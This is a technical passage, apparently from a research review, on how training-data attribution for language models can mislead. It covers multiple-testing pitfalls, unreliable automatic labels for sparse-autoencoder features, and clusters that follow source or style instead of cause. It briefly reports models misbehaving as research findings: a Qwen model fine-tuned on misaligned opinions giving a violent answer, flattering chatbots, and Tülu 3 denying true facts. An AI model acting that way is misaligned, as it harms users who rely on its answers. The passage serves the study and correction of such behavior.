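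*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a partial remedy by selecting features that predict an outcome after accounting for variables the analyst names. If the analyst included length or the number of exclamation marks, a feature that merely tracked these would be less likely to be selected. But this works only for confounding variables that the analyst has thought of and measured.

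#### Correcting for the number of tests

When there is too little data to split, the analyst can require stronger evidence for every candidate. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false hit. A less strict alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the reported ones. If 400 of 25,000 clusters have a p-value below 0.01, and chance alone would produce about 250, then roughly 250 of the 400 are probably false. The 400 clusters would be useless as a list of explanations but might be acceptable as leads to investigate. For research on text, *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends combining the generation of many hypotheses with formal tests designed for multiple hypotheses.

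Both corrections need an accurate count of the candidates, and both become unreliable if shared templates make the p-values wrong. A permutation test can help with the second problem. The analyst shuffles which templates belong to which cluster, repeats the entire search and records the highest score, then does this a thousand times. The highest score from the original search has to exceed most of the highest scores from the shuffled searches.

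Correcting for multiple tests during selection also doesn't protect later tests on the same selection from bias. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B within it. The second comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although A and B did not differ. The search had correctly found the region, but at the edges it tended to include voxels where noise happened to favor A. Similarly, an analyst may correctly find a cluster that promotes flattery but overestimate the effect, or wrongly conclude that the cluster promotes flattery more than some other trait.

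#### Fixing the hypothesis in advance

The protection that requires the least data is to name the cluster before looking at the behavior. A single hypothesis needs a z-score of only 1.64 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, compared with 4.6 for the best of 25,000. Since z-scores grow with the square root of the sample size, the search needs about eight times as much data to detect the same effect. For the test of a single hypothesis to be meaningful, the analyst must also fix other details in advance, such as the layer, the threshold, the test questions and the size of the effect that would count as a success. The drawback is that analysts can't name a cause they haven't thought of.

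*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) searches many features but keeps only a few hypotheses. The method trains an SAE on text embeddings without using the outcome of interest. It then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the SAE's features, with a penalty that forces most coefficients to zero, and adjusts the penalty until the desired number of features remains. A language model labels these features, and each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks."

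The researchers evaluated the hypotheses on held-out texts. For headlines, they used about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for tuning and 4,400 for the final evaluation. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for the other methods. If all 60 had been false, about three would have passed a test at the 5% level. The features behind the other 15 had also been selected on the training texts, so a report without held-out data could have presented all 60 as findings. Some of the 15 may have been real effects too weak to detect, and in others the feature may have predicted the outcome while its label did not.

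Movva and colleagues give a bound for this last possibility. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts on which the feature is active and texts on which it is not, and let $S(\hat Z)$ be the same difference for texts that do or do not fit the label. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\text{precision}\}}{\min\{P(\hat Z=0),P(Z=0)\}}$$

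Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. The denominator is close to 1 when the feature and the label are both rare. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of headlines and raises the click rate by 12 percentage points, and its label also fits 5% of headlines. If precision and recall are both 90%, the right-hand side is about 0.105, so the bound guarantees that headlines fitting the label gain at least 1.5 percentage points. If both are 85%, the bound no longer guarantees any gain, even if the feature passed every statistical test.

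## Inaccurate automatic labels for features and clusters

A feature can be linked to a model's behavior in a real and repeatable way and still have the wrong label. Few people who receive a concept explanation will read the texts behind it, so most rely on the label alone. SAEs typically have 16,000 to 260,000 features, too many for people to check by hand, so language models both write and check the labels.

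### How language models write and score labels

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe the standard process, which has three steps.

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show some of the active texts to a language model, the explainer, and ask it what they have in common. Its short answer becomes the label.
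3. Give the label to another language model, the scorer, together with new texts, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. The label's score measures how good the predictions are.

The explainer labels a feature from very few examples of its behavior. Jiang and colleagues describe giving it 10 phrases that activate the feature and 10 that don't. Many pipelines give it only the texts with the strongest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested labels for a small Gemma model and found that these texts often look coherent. The weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier.

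The scorer's task varies. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four common versions.

| Score | What the scorer does | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decides whether a text activates the feature | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature | 0.5 |
| Simulation | Predicts the strength of the feature on every token, which is then correlated with the true strength | 0 |
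| Purity | Rates how well texts fit the label. The score is high if the texts that fit are also those with the strongest activations | The share of texts that fit the label |

A detection score of 0.9 means that, given one text that activates the feature and one that doesn't, the scorer ranks the activating text higher 90% of the time. This is easier than it sounds because the inactive texts are usually a random sample, and random texts are easy to rule out.

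In a hypothetical example, a feature is active on one text in 1,000, while its label fits one text in 100, including all the active ones. A test with 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones will contain, on average, about half a text that fits the label without activating the feature, so a scorer that follows the label will be right more than 99% of the time. Yet in the full dataset, nine out of ten texts that fit the label don't activate the feature.

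### Types of error

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared 50 automatic labels with their own reading of the features and judged that 19 failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described a feature's input when its effect on the output explained it better, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. The sample was the first 50 features of one SAE, and the two researchers set the criteria, so the failure rate of 38% is only a rough guide.

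Most of the examples below come from their work. The others come from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which experts sorted features by type of failure, and from *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026), which counts how many features share a label.

| Error | Label | What people found on inspection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Video (a candidate label) | Recorded evidence, but not music videos | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
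| Too narrow | The phrase "so far" | Also "thus far" and "to date" | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
| Missed surface pattern | Short substrings | Tokens that end in "u" | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
| Missed context | The preposition "on" | Nouns to do with television | Parkhamchuk and Payne |
| No coherent pattern | Careful examination of records | An expert could not identify a concept, and several texts did not fit the label | Kim and colleagues |
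| One label for many features | Plural nouns | 101 different features, some of them specific to algebra or science | McCann |
| Right about the input, silent about the output | A pattern in the preceding text | The feature anticipates a next word related to applications | Parkhamchuk and Payne |

How much a labeling error matters depends on what the developer does with the explanation. Deleting every training example on which the feature is active doesn't involve the label. But a developer may also write a filter from the label, or tell the people who write training data to avoid what it describes. If the label is too broad, the filter also removes harmless examples, and if it is too narrow, the filter misses some harmful ones.

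Labels that are too broad seem to be the more common problem. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad and proposes testing them on close negatives, which are inactive sentences that resemble the active ones. For the label "video", a sentence about a music video would be a close negative. In the invented example above, if all 50 inactive texts fitted the label, the apparently perfect score would fall to chance, because the label wouldn't distinguish them from the active texts. A low score on close negatives doesn't always mean that the explainer did badly, because the feature itself may have no clean boundary.

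A language model that writes labels can also easily miss surface patterns, because it processes text as tokens and often has trouble detecting spellings, such as a final "u", from a handful of examples. It may also produce a more interesting label instead of a correct one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, raise the possibility that some features selected as "reasoning" features respond to wording that accompanies reasoning rather than to reasoning itself.

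The last row of the table is harder to judge, because the label may be true. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were easier to explain by what the model was about to write than by what it had read. One remedy is to artificially strengthen the feature while the model writes and label it by how the text changes. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work that scored such labels by how well they predict the change.

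In concept-level attribution, whether a label should describe a feature's inputs or its effect on the output depends on how the label is used. A group of training examples consists of texts on which a feature is active, so the group's label should describe those texts. A claim that the feature helps produce the behavior is about its effect on the output, and a label written from input texts is not evidence for that claim.

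### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues ran a much larger check, on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each labeled every feature, and one of them also did the scoring. Three researchers with interpretability experience then sorted the features, using a tool that shows each feature's labels and scores next to 20 texts that activate it, some weakly and some strongly.

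One category in the tool covers pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily. For instance, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, so an analyst would notice the gap only by comparing the two features. A group of training examples built from the "sta" feature would leave out every example about states.

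| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained by its labels | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| No coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Labels missed a surface pattern | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Labels missed the context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Features the expert personally placed in a category | 88 | 85 | 106 |

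If these figures are roughly right, better explainers would not help much, because the explainer was at fault for only 5 to 9% of the features. Almost half of the features had no coherent meaning to name, but an explainer that has to produce a label will still label them.

Automatic scores were poor at identifying features with no coherent pattern. Kim and colleagues tested a rule that replaced the experts' judgment with cutoffs on these scores, and compared the results with a reference set of 233 features. The rule passed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as incoherent, while individual experts identified 67 to 87%. One possible reason is that even a vague label can be enough to distinguish texts that activate a feature from random ones. Stricter cutoffs would pass fewer incoherent features but also reject more good labels.

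The experts more often made the opposite mistake of missing well-explained features. They recognized 55 to 75% of those in the reference set, compared with 84% for the rule. They may therefore have been too strict, in which case the true share of good labels is higher than the table shows.

The reference set is not an independent standard. One of the paper's authors and a language model labeled the 233 features separately, and the author made the final decisions after reading the model's reasons. The categories also leave room for disagreement. For example, a feature that responds to two unrelated things may look as if it has no pattern.

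A bigger limitation is that the experts inspected about 1% of the features or less. A classifier learned from their decisions and sorted the rest, using clues such as the scores and the agreement between the three labels. Kim and colleagues measured its accuracy with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category, averages the results, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The classifier probably does better on ordinary features, because the reference set contains many that the tool selected for their difficulty. Still, the close agreement between the three columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three classifiers relied on the same clues. The result supports the broad conclusion that incoherent features are common, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a particular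 label is right.

### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly and still fail to distinguish it from other features. McCann reanalyzed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labeled for an earlier project. The experts had used only 235 different labels, an average of 3.07 features per label. More than half of the labels applied to only one feature each, but 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other.

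McCann also measured how much uncertainty remains after someone reads a label. If $n_a$ features have label $a$ and there are $N$ features in all, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

$$H=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

A feature with a unique label adds nothing to the sum, because $\log_2 1=0$. For the 722 features, $H$ is 2.85 bits, the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85}\approx 7.2$). Without labels, $H$ would be 9.5 bits, so the labels supply 70% of the information needed to pick out a feature.

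Detection scores don't reveal this problem because they test one feature at a time, so "plural nouns" can score high for each of the 101 features that carry it. McCann proves that two features with the same label and exactly the same active texts must get the same score, but such features would hardly need different labels. The problem matters more when two features respond to different kinds of plural nouns. A text that activates only one of them would show that the label is too broad for the other, but a random sample of the other's inactive texts will seldom include one.

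McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For each feature, the analyst finds the neighbors, which are the features with the most similar activity. The scorer then sees two texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only a neighbor, and picks the one that better fits the label. A label that fits both features equally well will score about 0.5. With eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection query. McCann did not test the proposal on automatic labels.

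The figure of 3.07 probably doesn't apply to other SAEs. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels in the collection concern the singular and plural, so the features cover a narrow area where repetition is likely. Many labels also repeat across layers, which couldn't happen in an attribution study that uses one SAE at one layer. On the other hand, the human annotators could examine each feature in detail and sometimes added notes such as "algebra contexts", which are missing from an automatic pipeline that keeps only a three-word label.

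When two features share a label, attribution can point a developer to the wrong data. Suppose one feature is active when an answer agrees with a true claim, another is active when an answer agrees with a false claim, and an explainer labels both "agreeing with the user". If the second feature's examples caused a chatbot to accept that penguins can fly, the label is accurate, but a developer who looks it up and removes the first feature's examples will not fix the error. The mistake is easily avoided by reporting the feature's number and some of its texts with the label.

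### Labels in other languages and on similar texts

An explainer that sees mostly English texts may write a label that sounds universal. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so a sentence can appear in both with the same wording and meaning.

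The test used features of Gemma-3-27B and 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian translation, and a miss is a case in which it is not.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
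|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At the deepest of the four layers, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Some of this gap comes from the design, which favors English and Russian by selecting features that respond to them. But neither Serbian column has that advantage, and at layer 53 the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. The ratio was almost the same with labels from a second language model. Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that were rare in the model's training data. This fits the order of the columns but has not been tested.

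The features still responded to Serbian. They were inactive 77 to 96% of the time on unrelated sentences, but only 34.6% of the time even on Serbian in Cyrillic. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier counted as a miss.

Karne checked 60 of the missed sentences by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly fitted the texts that activated the feature most strongly. But the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the remaining cases, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the concept. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The miss rates therefore include both cases where a feature fails to recognize its concept in Serbian and cases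 where the label was already wrong in English. Karne did this check alone and knew which script each feature had missed.

The opposite failure occurs when a text fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens without relying on labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that also activate it.

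From an SAE with a million features, they tested 2,061 that were frequent enough and remained active on short extracts. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. A high label score was therefore usually a good sign, since about 94% of these features were active on more than half of the new texts. This share may be lower among the excluded features, which were rarer or depended on more context.

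In a blinded comparison that supports the method, human judges rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real texts that activate it. The rate for other real activating texts was 83%. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the instructions in early trials, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, which they attributed to labels that were sometimes too general.

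Low sensitivity affects a retraining test even when nobody uses the label. Suppose a feature is active on only half of the flattering answers in a dataset. If a developer deletes the answers on which it is active and retrains the model, the other half remain, and the model may still learn to flatter. The developer could then wrongly conclude that flattering answers had not been the cause.

### How much the scores depend on chance

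An analyst can reliably use label scores to discard the features with the worst labels only if the scores are stable. van der Ben and colleagues tested their stability on SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one factor at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of active texts from it, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They also compared SAEs of different designs, a comparison researchers often use the scores to make.

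For all four scores and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the SAE's design. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. For purity, the draw accounted for 67% on one model and 62% on the other. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

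Developers who want to know which labels to trust need scores that separate one feature from another. The intraclass correlation measures this:

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the scoring is repeated. When detection scoring was repeated with different random draws, $r$ was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus, so most of the apparent differences between features were noise. Lists of the ten highest-scoring features from two different draws overlapped about as much as random lists would.

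Averaging over repeated draws reduces the noise. By a standard formula from psychological testing, the average of $n$ draws has a reliability of

$$r_n=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus to reach 0.75, a conventional threshold for good reliability. The estimates of $r$ for simulation and purity were zero or slightly negative, so there is no sign that averaging would help. The study had at most 267 features per condition and used a single scorer, so these numbers may differ in other settings.

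Rewording the labels made much less difference. With the texts held fixed, $r$ was above 0.8 for detection and simulation on both models, so a scorer can respond consistently to what a label means. The instability comes mainly from the small sample of texts used to write and test each label.

High interpretability scores also don't guarantee that an SAE has found anything meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

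#### Human experts with lower scores than machines

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three ways to label the same 27 features. Delphi, a widely used open-source tool, generates each label in one attempt from texts that activate the feature. Their own agent could also run experiments, such as writing new sentences to test a hypothesis. Human interpretability researchers wrote the third set of labels, and they could test prompts and artificially strengthen features.

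| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the human labels were more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply, because they covered weak activations and exceptions. The experts may also have written worse labels, but the comparison offers some support for Parkhamchuk and Payne's explanation. For the feature in the table of errors, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", but scored only 59%. Any text that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one, and the added phrases are rare in random texts, so a careful reader should have done about equally well with either. The scorer, a small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), probably misapplied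 the longer label.

The last column supports the same interpretation. It shows how close a label's embedding is to the embeddings of active and inactive texts, which doesn't require a language model's judgment. The human labels scored nearly the same as the others on this measure. But 27 features and one scorer are too few to establish how good the human labels were. A stronger scorer might have narrowed the gap.

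A pipeline that selects labels by their scores will favor short, simple ones. The agent once tried 45 rephrasings for a gain of 2%, without investigating the feature any further. A script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. Choosing a label this way is post hoc selection, and it inflates the winning score just as choosing the best of 25,000 clusters does. Scoring the chosen label on new texts would remove the inflation, but the pipeline would still favor labels that suit the scorer.

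#### Scoring features without labels

Paulo and Belrose avoid the problem by not using labels. In their intruder test, a judge sees five short texts, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On 105 features of a small model, people succeeded 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. About a third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A language model's scores agreed well with the human scores (rank correlation 0.83).

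This test can screen out features that have no coherent pattern before an explainer invents one. Kim and colleagues found score-based rules weakest on such features. A good result doesn't show that a later label will be right, since people can recognize a resemblance and still describe it badly. The test may also be easy to pass on a broad resemblance, because the intruder is an arbitrary text that activates some other feature. A developer who wants an explanation in words still needs a label and has to check it.

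### A Gemma label for data that trained Qwen

Kowal and colleagues' study of Concept Influence shows how much an interpretation can depend on a single label. In one example, a Qwen2.5-7B model that they had fine-tuned on a dataset of opinions, half of them misaligned, gave a violent answer about revenge. In their analysis, the most influential feature for the "evil" direction was labeled "assertions related to historical contexts of slavery and race relations", but the answer was about buying and using a weapon and mentioned neither slavery nor race.

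The feature belongs to the Gemma SAE, and its label comes from Neuronpedia, an online directory of features. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by their activations in Gemma, then summed each group's influence in Qwen. They used the label only to present the result, so it did not affect the calculation.

| Claim | If the label is wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost all of the influence of this group comes from misaligned examples | Still holds |
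| The group ranks first for influence on the "evil" direction | Still holds |
| Removing the top-ranked groups reduces the "evil" trait more when Concept Influence does the ranking than when ordinary influence functions do | Still holds |
| Opinions about slavery and race contributed to the violent answer | Loses its support |
| Concept Influence finds data closer in meaning to the behavior than ordinary influence functions do | Loses much of its support, since the comparison relies on the labels from both methods |

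The label may be inaccurate in this setting because an explainer would have written it from texts that activated the feature in some general collection, and fine-tuning examples may activate the same feature for a different reason. In the published samples, the misaligned answers make sweeping accusations about Muslims and about Germany's role in Europe, whereas the aligned answers decline to take sides. If the feature responds to hostile claims about groups of people, it could have been labeled from texts about slavery and still be active on many of the misaligned answers. The label would then be too narrow. The feature might instead respond to confident assertions of any kind. The published samples are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

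Even a correct label would not show that Qwen has a matching concept or used it in the answer about revenge. Researchers can still use Gemma to sort the data. Jiang and colleagues also use one model to read texts written by others, and their claims are about the texts. The problem arises only if someone treats the label as a description of Qwen's reasoning.

Kowal and colleagues also report that the feature's influence score was almost 2,000 times that of the top feature under ordinary influence functions. This ratio adds little support for the label or the method, because the two scores have different units. Ordinary influence measures a change in the loss, while Concept Influence measures a change in an activation. Concept Influence is also proportional to the length of the concept vector $v$, so doubling $v$ would double every score without changing the ranking.

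Checking the label would take much less work than computing the influence scores. An analyst could have people or a language model mark which training examples concern slavery or race relations, without telling them which ones activate the feature. If they mark most of the active examples and leave most of the inactive ones unmarked, the label fits this dataset. Misaligned answers on other subjects would be the most useful negative examples, because a feature for hostile claims would be active on many of them.

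If the label fails, the analyst can write a new one from the data at hand. Jiang and colleagues did this for the 200 features that differed most between the models they compared, to reduce the effect of bad labels. But relabeling can introduce a new error if the analyst tells the explainer which behavior needs explaining or gives it only the most influential examples. An explainer given only violent or hateful answers will probably write a label about violence or hatred, whether or not the feature distinguishes those answers from the rest of the dataset. The analyst should therefore give it a random sample of the examples that activate the feature, along with similar examples that don't, and tell it nothing about the revenge answer.

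## Clusters that follow style or source instead of the cause

A cluster can pass every statistical test and have an accurate label that names a property that didn't cause the model's behavior, because the texts in a cluster usually have several things in common. For example, a set of chemistry questions may all come from one quiz, share a layout and have very short answers. If a model trained on them starts giving very short answers to everything, the label "chemistry" is accurate, but the cause may be the length of the answers in the training data rather than their subject.

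A surface property, such as format or source, may or may not cause a behavior. To measure the effect of a single property, let $B(D)$ be how often the behavior occurs in a model trained on dataset $D$, and let $D'$ be the same dataset with one property changed and the rest held fixed. The effect of the change is

$$\Delta=B(D')-B(D)$$

The property is part of the causal content if $\Delta$ is larger than the differences between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Under this definition, style is causal content whenever changing it alone changes the behavior.

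### A topic that stands in for a format

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 questions, 200 of them about chemistry, and a model trained on it often gives bare answers, meaning answers without explanation. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Questions | Number | Bare answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, multiple choice | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Chemistry, open | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Other topics, multiple choice | 20 | 19 | 95% |
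| Other topics, open | 780 | 39 | 5% |

In the chemistry cluster, 86% of the answers are bare, compared with 7% elsewhere. But within each question format, the topic makes no difference. Chemistry is linked to bare answers only because most of the chemistry questions are multiple choice.

Deleting the cluster would not expose the mistake, because it would remove 180 of the 200 multiple-choice questions. The retrained model would probably give fewer bare answers, and the developer would take this as confirmation that chemistry was the cause. To separate topic from format, the developer has to change one and keep the other, for example by replacing the 180 chemistry questions with multiple-choice history questions that also have bare answers. If the new model gives bare answers as often as the original did, the topic did not matter.

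### Why embeddings group texts by source

Embedding models are supposed to place texts with similar meanings close together, but their training also leaves texts from the same source close together. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because developers often fill each training batch from a single source. The model learns to distinguish meanings within that source but is seldom trained on matching texts from different sources, so the sources can end up in different regions of the embedding space. In multilingual models, large amounts of text in a single language can separate the languages in the same way.

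K-means can group texts by source instead of topic when source has a larger effect on their embeddings. Suppose that a change of topic moves an embedding by 1 unit and a change of source moves it by 2 units in a perpendicular direction. A tweet and a congressional bill about immigration are then 2 units apart, while a tweet about immigration and a tweet about farming are 1 unit apart. K-means with two centers would group the texts into tweets and bills, although the analyst may have hoped for immigration and farming.

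Fan and colleagues measured this on newspaper articles, summaries of bills and executive orders, each with one of 21 topic labels. They ran k-means with 21 clusters and computed purity, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Across ten embedding models, purity was between 21% and 33%. After they removed information about the source, purity rose for every model, to between 30% and 48%.

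The removal method looks for a projection $P$ that changes the embeddings $X$ as little as possible while leaving them uncorrelated with the source $C$:

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}\,\|PX-X\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Cov}(PX,C)=0$$

With two sources, the condition means that both have the same average embedding afterwards. The gains were sometimes much larger for languages. Fan and colleagues used German and Italian summaries of Swiss court cases to search for their counterparts in the other language. One model ranked the right text first 17.5% of the time before the removal and 82.6% afterwards.

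In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to recover the source or language of texts from their unprocessed embeddings. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored at least 0.986 on all six collections of texts. K-means clustering also grouped the texts by language without labels. For the Swiss summaries in German, French and Italian, removing the differences between the k-means clusters worked as well as removing those between the actual languages.

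However, clusters don't always follow the source, even when the embeddings contain information about it. Kiepura and colleagues compared two embedding models on summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three publishers. A linear classifier could recover the publisher from either model's embeddings. But the agreement between clusters and publishers was 0.74 for one model and 0.08 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An analyst therefore can't assume that clusters follow the source, but can check in minutes with a table of clusters against sources if the dataset records where each example came from.

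There is less evidence on style. Kiepura and colleagues examined only language and source, and note that their findings may not carry over to genre, writing style or author. Sources differ in style, so style may explain some of the separation between them, but these experiments can't show how much.

Removing the source from the embeddings before clustering can also hide a cause. If nearly all the flattering answers in a dataset came from one supplier, removing the supplier would also remove much of what sets flattery apart from the other answers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the projection can distort the content when content and source are related. The removal is also incomplete. After Kiepura and colleagues used the recorded languages to remove language from the embeddings of the Swiss summaries, linear classifiers scored only 0.58 at identifying the language, but a small neural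 network scored 0.92.

### Style as the cause: TURF and Tülu 3

Sometimes a model does learn from the style or source of its training data, and a developer who removes these from the analysis will miss the explanation. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that this is common because developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets. Each dataset teaches one behavior and has its own patterns of wording, and a model can learn to treat that wording as a cue for the behavior.

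They built TURF, a tool to find such signals, and applied it to Tülu 3, an open model that the research institute Ai2 released with its full training data. TURF uses five steps to trace a failure back to the model's roughly 940,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples.

1. A language model describes each training question with ten short attributes, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and each training answer with ten more. TURF embeds all the attributes and groups those of the questions into 25,000 clusters with k-means.
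2. Given a failing answer, a language model lists ten attributes of it without being told what counts as a failure. A second language model, which has that information, picks the three attributes most responsible. The paper calls each of these a crux.
3. For each crux, TURF retrieves the 1,000 attributes of training answers with the most similar embeddings.
4. It looks up the questions that belong to these answers and counts how often each cluster of question attributes occurs among them.
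5. It matches the ten attributes of the failing question to their nearest clusters and reports the one with the highest count as the trigger.

Two of these choices address problems described earlier. Murray and colleagues first tried embedding whole questions, but meaning and syntax were hard to separate in the results, so they switched to short attributes that each describe one aspect. They also found that a single judge that could see the failure criteria tended to repeat them instead of describing the answer. The last step is still post hoc selection, but from ten candidates per crux instead of 25,000.

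In one case, Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF returned "The query employs highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with 831 of 1,000 hits. A word search gave this some support, since "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Murray and colleagues did not reword the coding questions and retrain the model, so the evidence that formal wording caused the behavior is correlational.

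#### Changing the prompt

For two other behaviors, Murray and colleagues changed the style of the test questions. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of the prompts in one of Tülu 3's math datasets but in only 0.07% of those in the others. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers use a Python module called sympy. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it has to invent the module's output. When they added LaTeX to problems from another source without changing the mathematics, the model's use of sympy rose by 50% and its accuracy fell.

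They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which use headings such as "Context:" and require answers such as "Yes" or "No". The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, often just a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. A comparison model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

Because the researchers changed only the style of the questions, these results show that style can trigger the behaviors in the trained model. They are weaker evidence about which training data taught it to respond this way. The uneven distribution of LaTeX makes the first dataset a likely source. The comparison with Qwen2 makes Tülu 3's data a likely source of the short answers, but the two models differ in more than their data.

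#### Changing the training data

Murray and colleagues retrained models to test two more explanations. The simpler one is about why Tülu 3 ends solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, and when a question has parts numbered 1 and 2, 93% of the answers contain the phrase. The researchers deleted only the phrase from the answers. Models trained only on the edited answers never used it, which also rules out pretraining as its origin. When the training data mixed original and edited answers, the phrase became more common as the number of original answers increased and less common as the number of edited ones increased. This test comes very close to changing only one property, though the result is hardly surprising.

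The other experiment examined a less obvious failure, in which Tülu 3 denied true facts about inventions, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. A dataset of about 11,000 examples teaches the model to push back against users, and about 250 of them pair a question like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" with a denial. The researchers varied the number of these denials and added varying numbers of questions in the same form about true inventions, with answers that accepted the premise. Removing denials and adding acceptances each reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time.

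Adding true inventions changed the answers but kept the form of the questions, so the content of the answers mattered. The wording of the questions may also have mattered, but the experiment did not include reworded versions of the 250 denials. A developer could test this by rewriting their questions in another form, such as "Is it true that James Watt invented the airplane?", and retraining. Removing the rest of the pushback dataset also lowered the overall rate of denials, so a label that named only the 250 examples would leave out part of the cause.

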